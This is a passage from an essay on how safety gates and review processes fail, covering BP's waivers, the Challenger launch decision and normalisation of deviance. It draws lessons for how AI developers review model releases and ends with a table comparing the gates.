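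An AI developer could copy BP's calculation by asking anyone who wants a waiver to write down the chance and cost of a failure. The estimates would be much rougher because the developer has less experience of similar failures. BP also expected to bear most of the costs itself in these two examples, while an AI developer would have to include possible harm to the public.

### The night before the Challenger launch

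The Challenger disaster shows how people can weaken a gate during the review itself, as well as through the earlier waivers. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA on a conference call that they were worried the rubber seals in the booster joints would not work in the cold. The seals had been at 53°F during the coldest previous launch, and the engineers advised NASA not to launch below that temperature.

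NASA's managers challenged the advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections, and one of them signed the approval. It was 36°F at launch the next morning. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

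Mulloy's objection would be reasonable in many reviews, because people who want to stop a project can also invent criteria at the last moment. But NASA had known about the seal damage for months and could have set a temperature limit earlier. Without one, the two sides had to argue about limited data the night before the launch.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas a flight review would normally expect them to prove it was safe. They had evidence of a danger but couldn't show that the seals would definitely fail.

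In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal because shuttles kept returning safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Each successful flight made the next one easier to approve, although the design had not become any safer.

AI developers could make the same mistake if they treat months without a disaster as proof that a known weakness doesn't matter. The burden of proof also matters, since OpenAI's testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update in 2025. But a company that hosts its own model can release it in stages, which isn't possible with a rocket launch. One disaster also can't show how often documented reviews fail.

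### How the gates differed

| Case | Were the criteria fixed in advance? | Who decided? | What followed when a project or team fell short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's ready-made rule | Yes | The manager, who had committed to the rule | More managers stopped, but not all |
| Liang's market-share minimum | Yes | A student acting as manager | Most continued after a narrow miss |
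| Eight hospitals | Yes, as a list of steps | The surgical team | The team could correct the omission before going on |
| Ontario | Yes, as a list of steps | The surgical team | Teams often recorded an incomplete check as complete |
| Software boards | It varied | A manager or board outside the team | The board could refuse the change |
| BP | Yes | A committee with members from inside and outside the project | The committee granted waivers |
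| US weapons programmes | Yes | Senior defence officials | Many programmes went ahead |
| Challenger | A constraint on the seals, but no temperature limit for them | NASA managers, after Thiokol's approval | NASA waived the constraint |

Most of these gates had criteria fixed in advance, so having fixed criteria can't explain why some worked much better than others. The consequences of falling short varied more. Liang's students and the weapons programmes could miss a requirement and continue, while staff in the eight hospitals could correct an omission before it hurt the patient. But the cases differ in so many other ways that the table can't prove that consequences made the difference. An experiment could test this by giving every participant the same threshold and letting only half overrule it.
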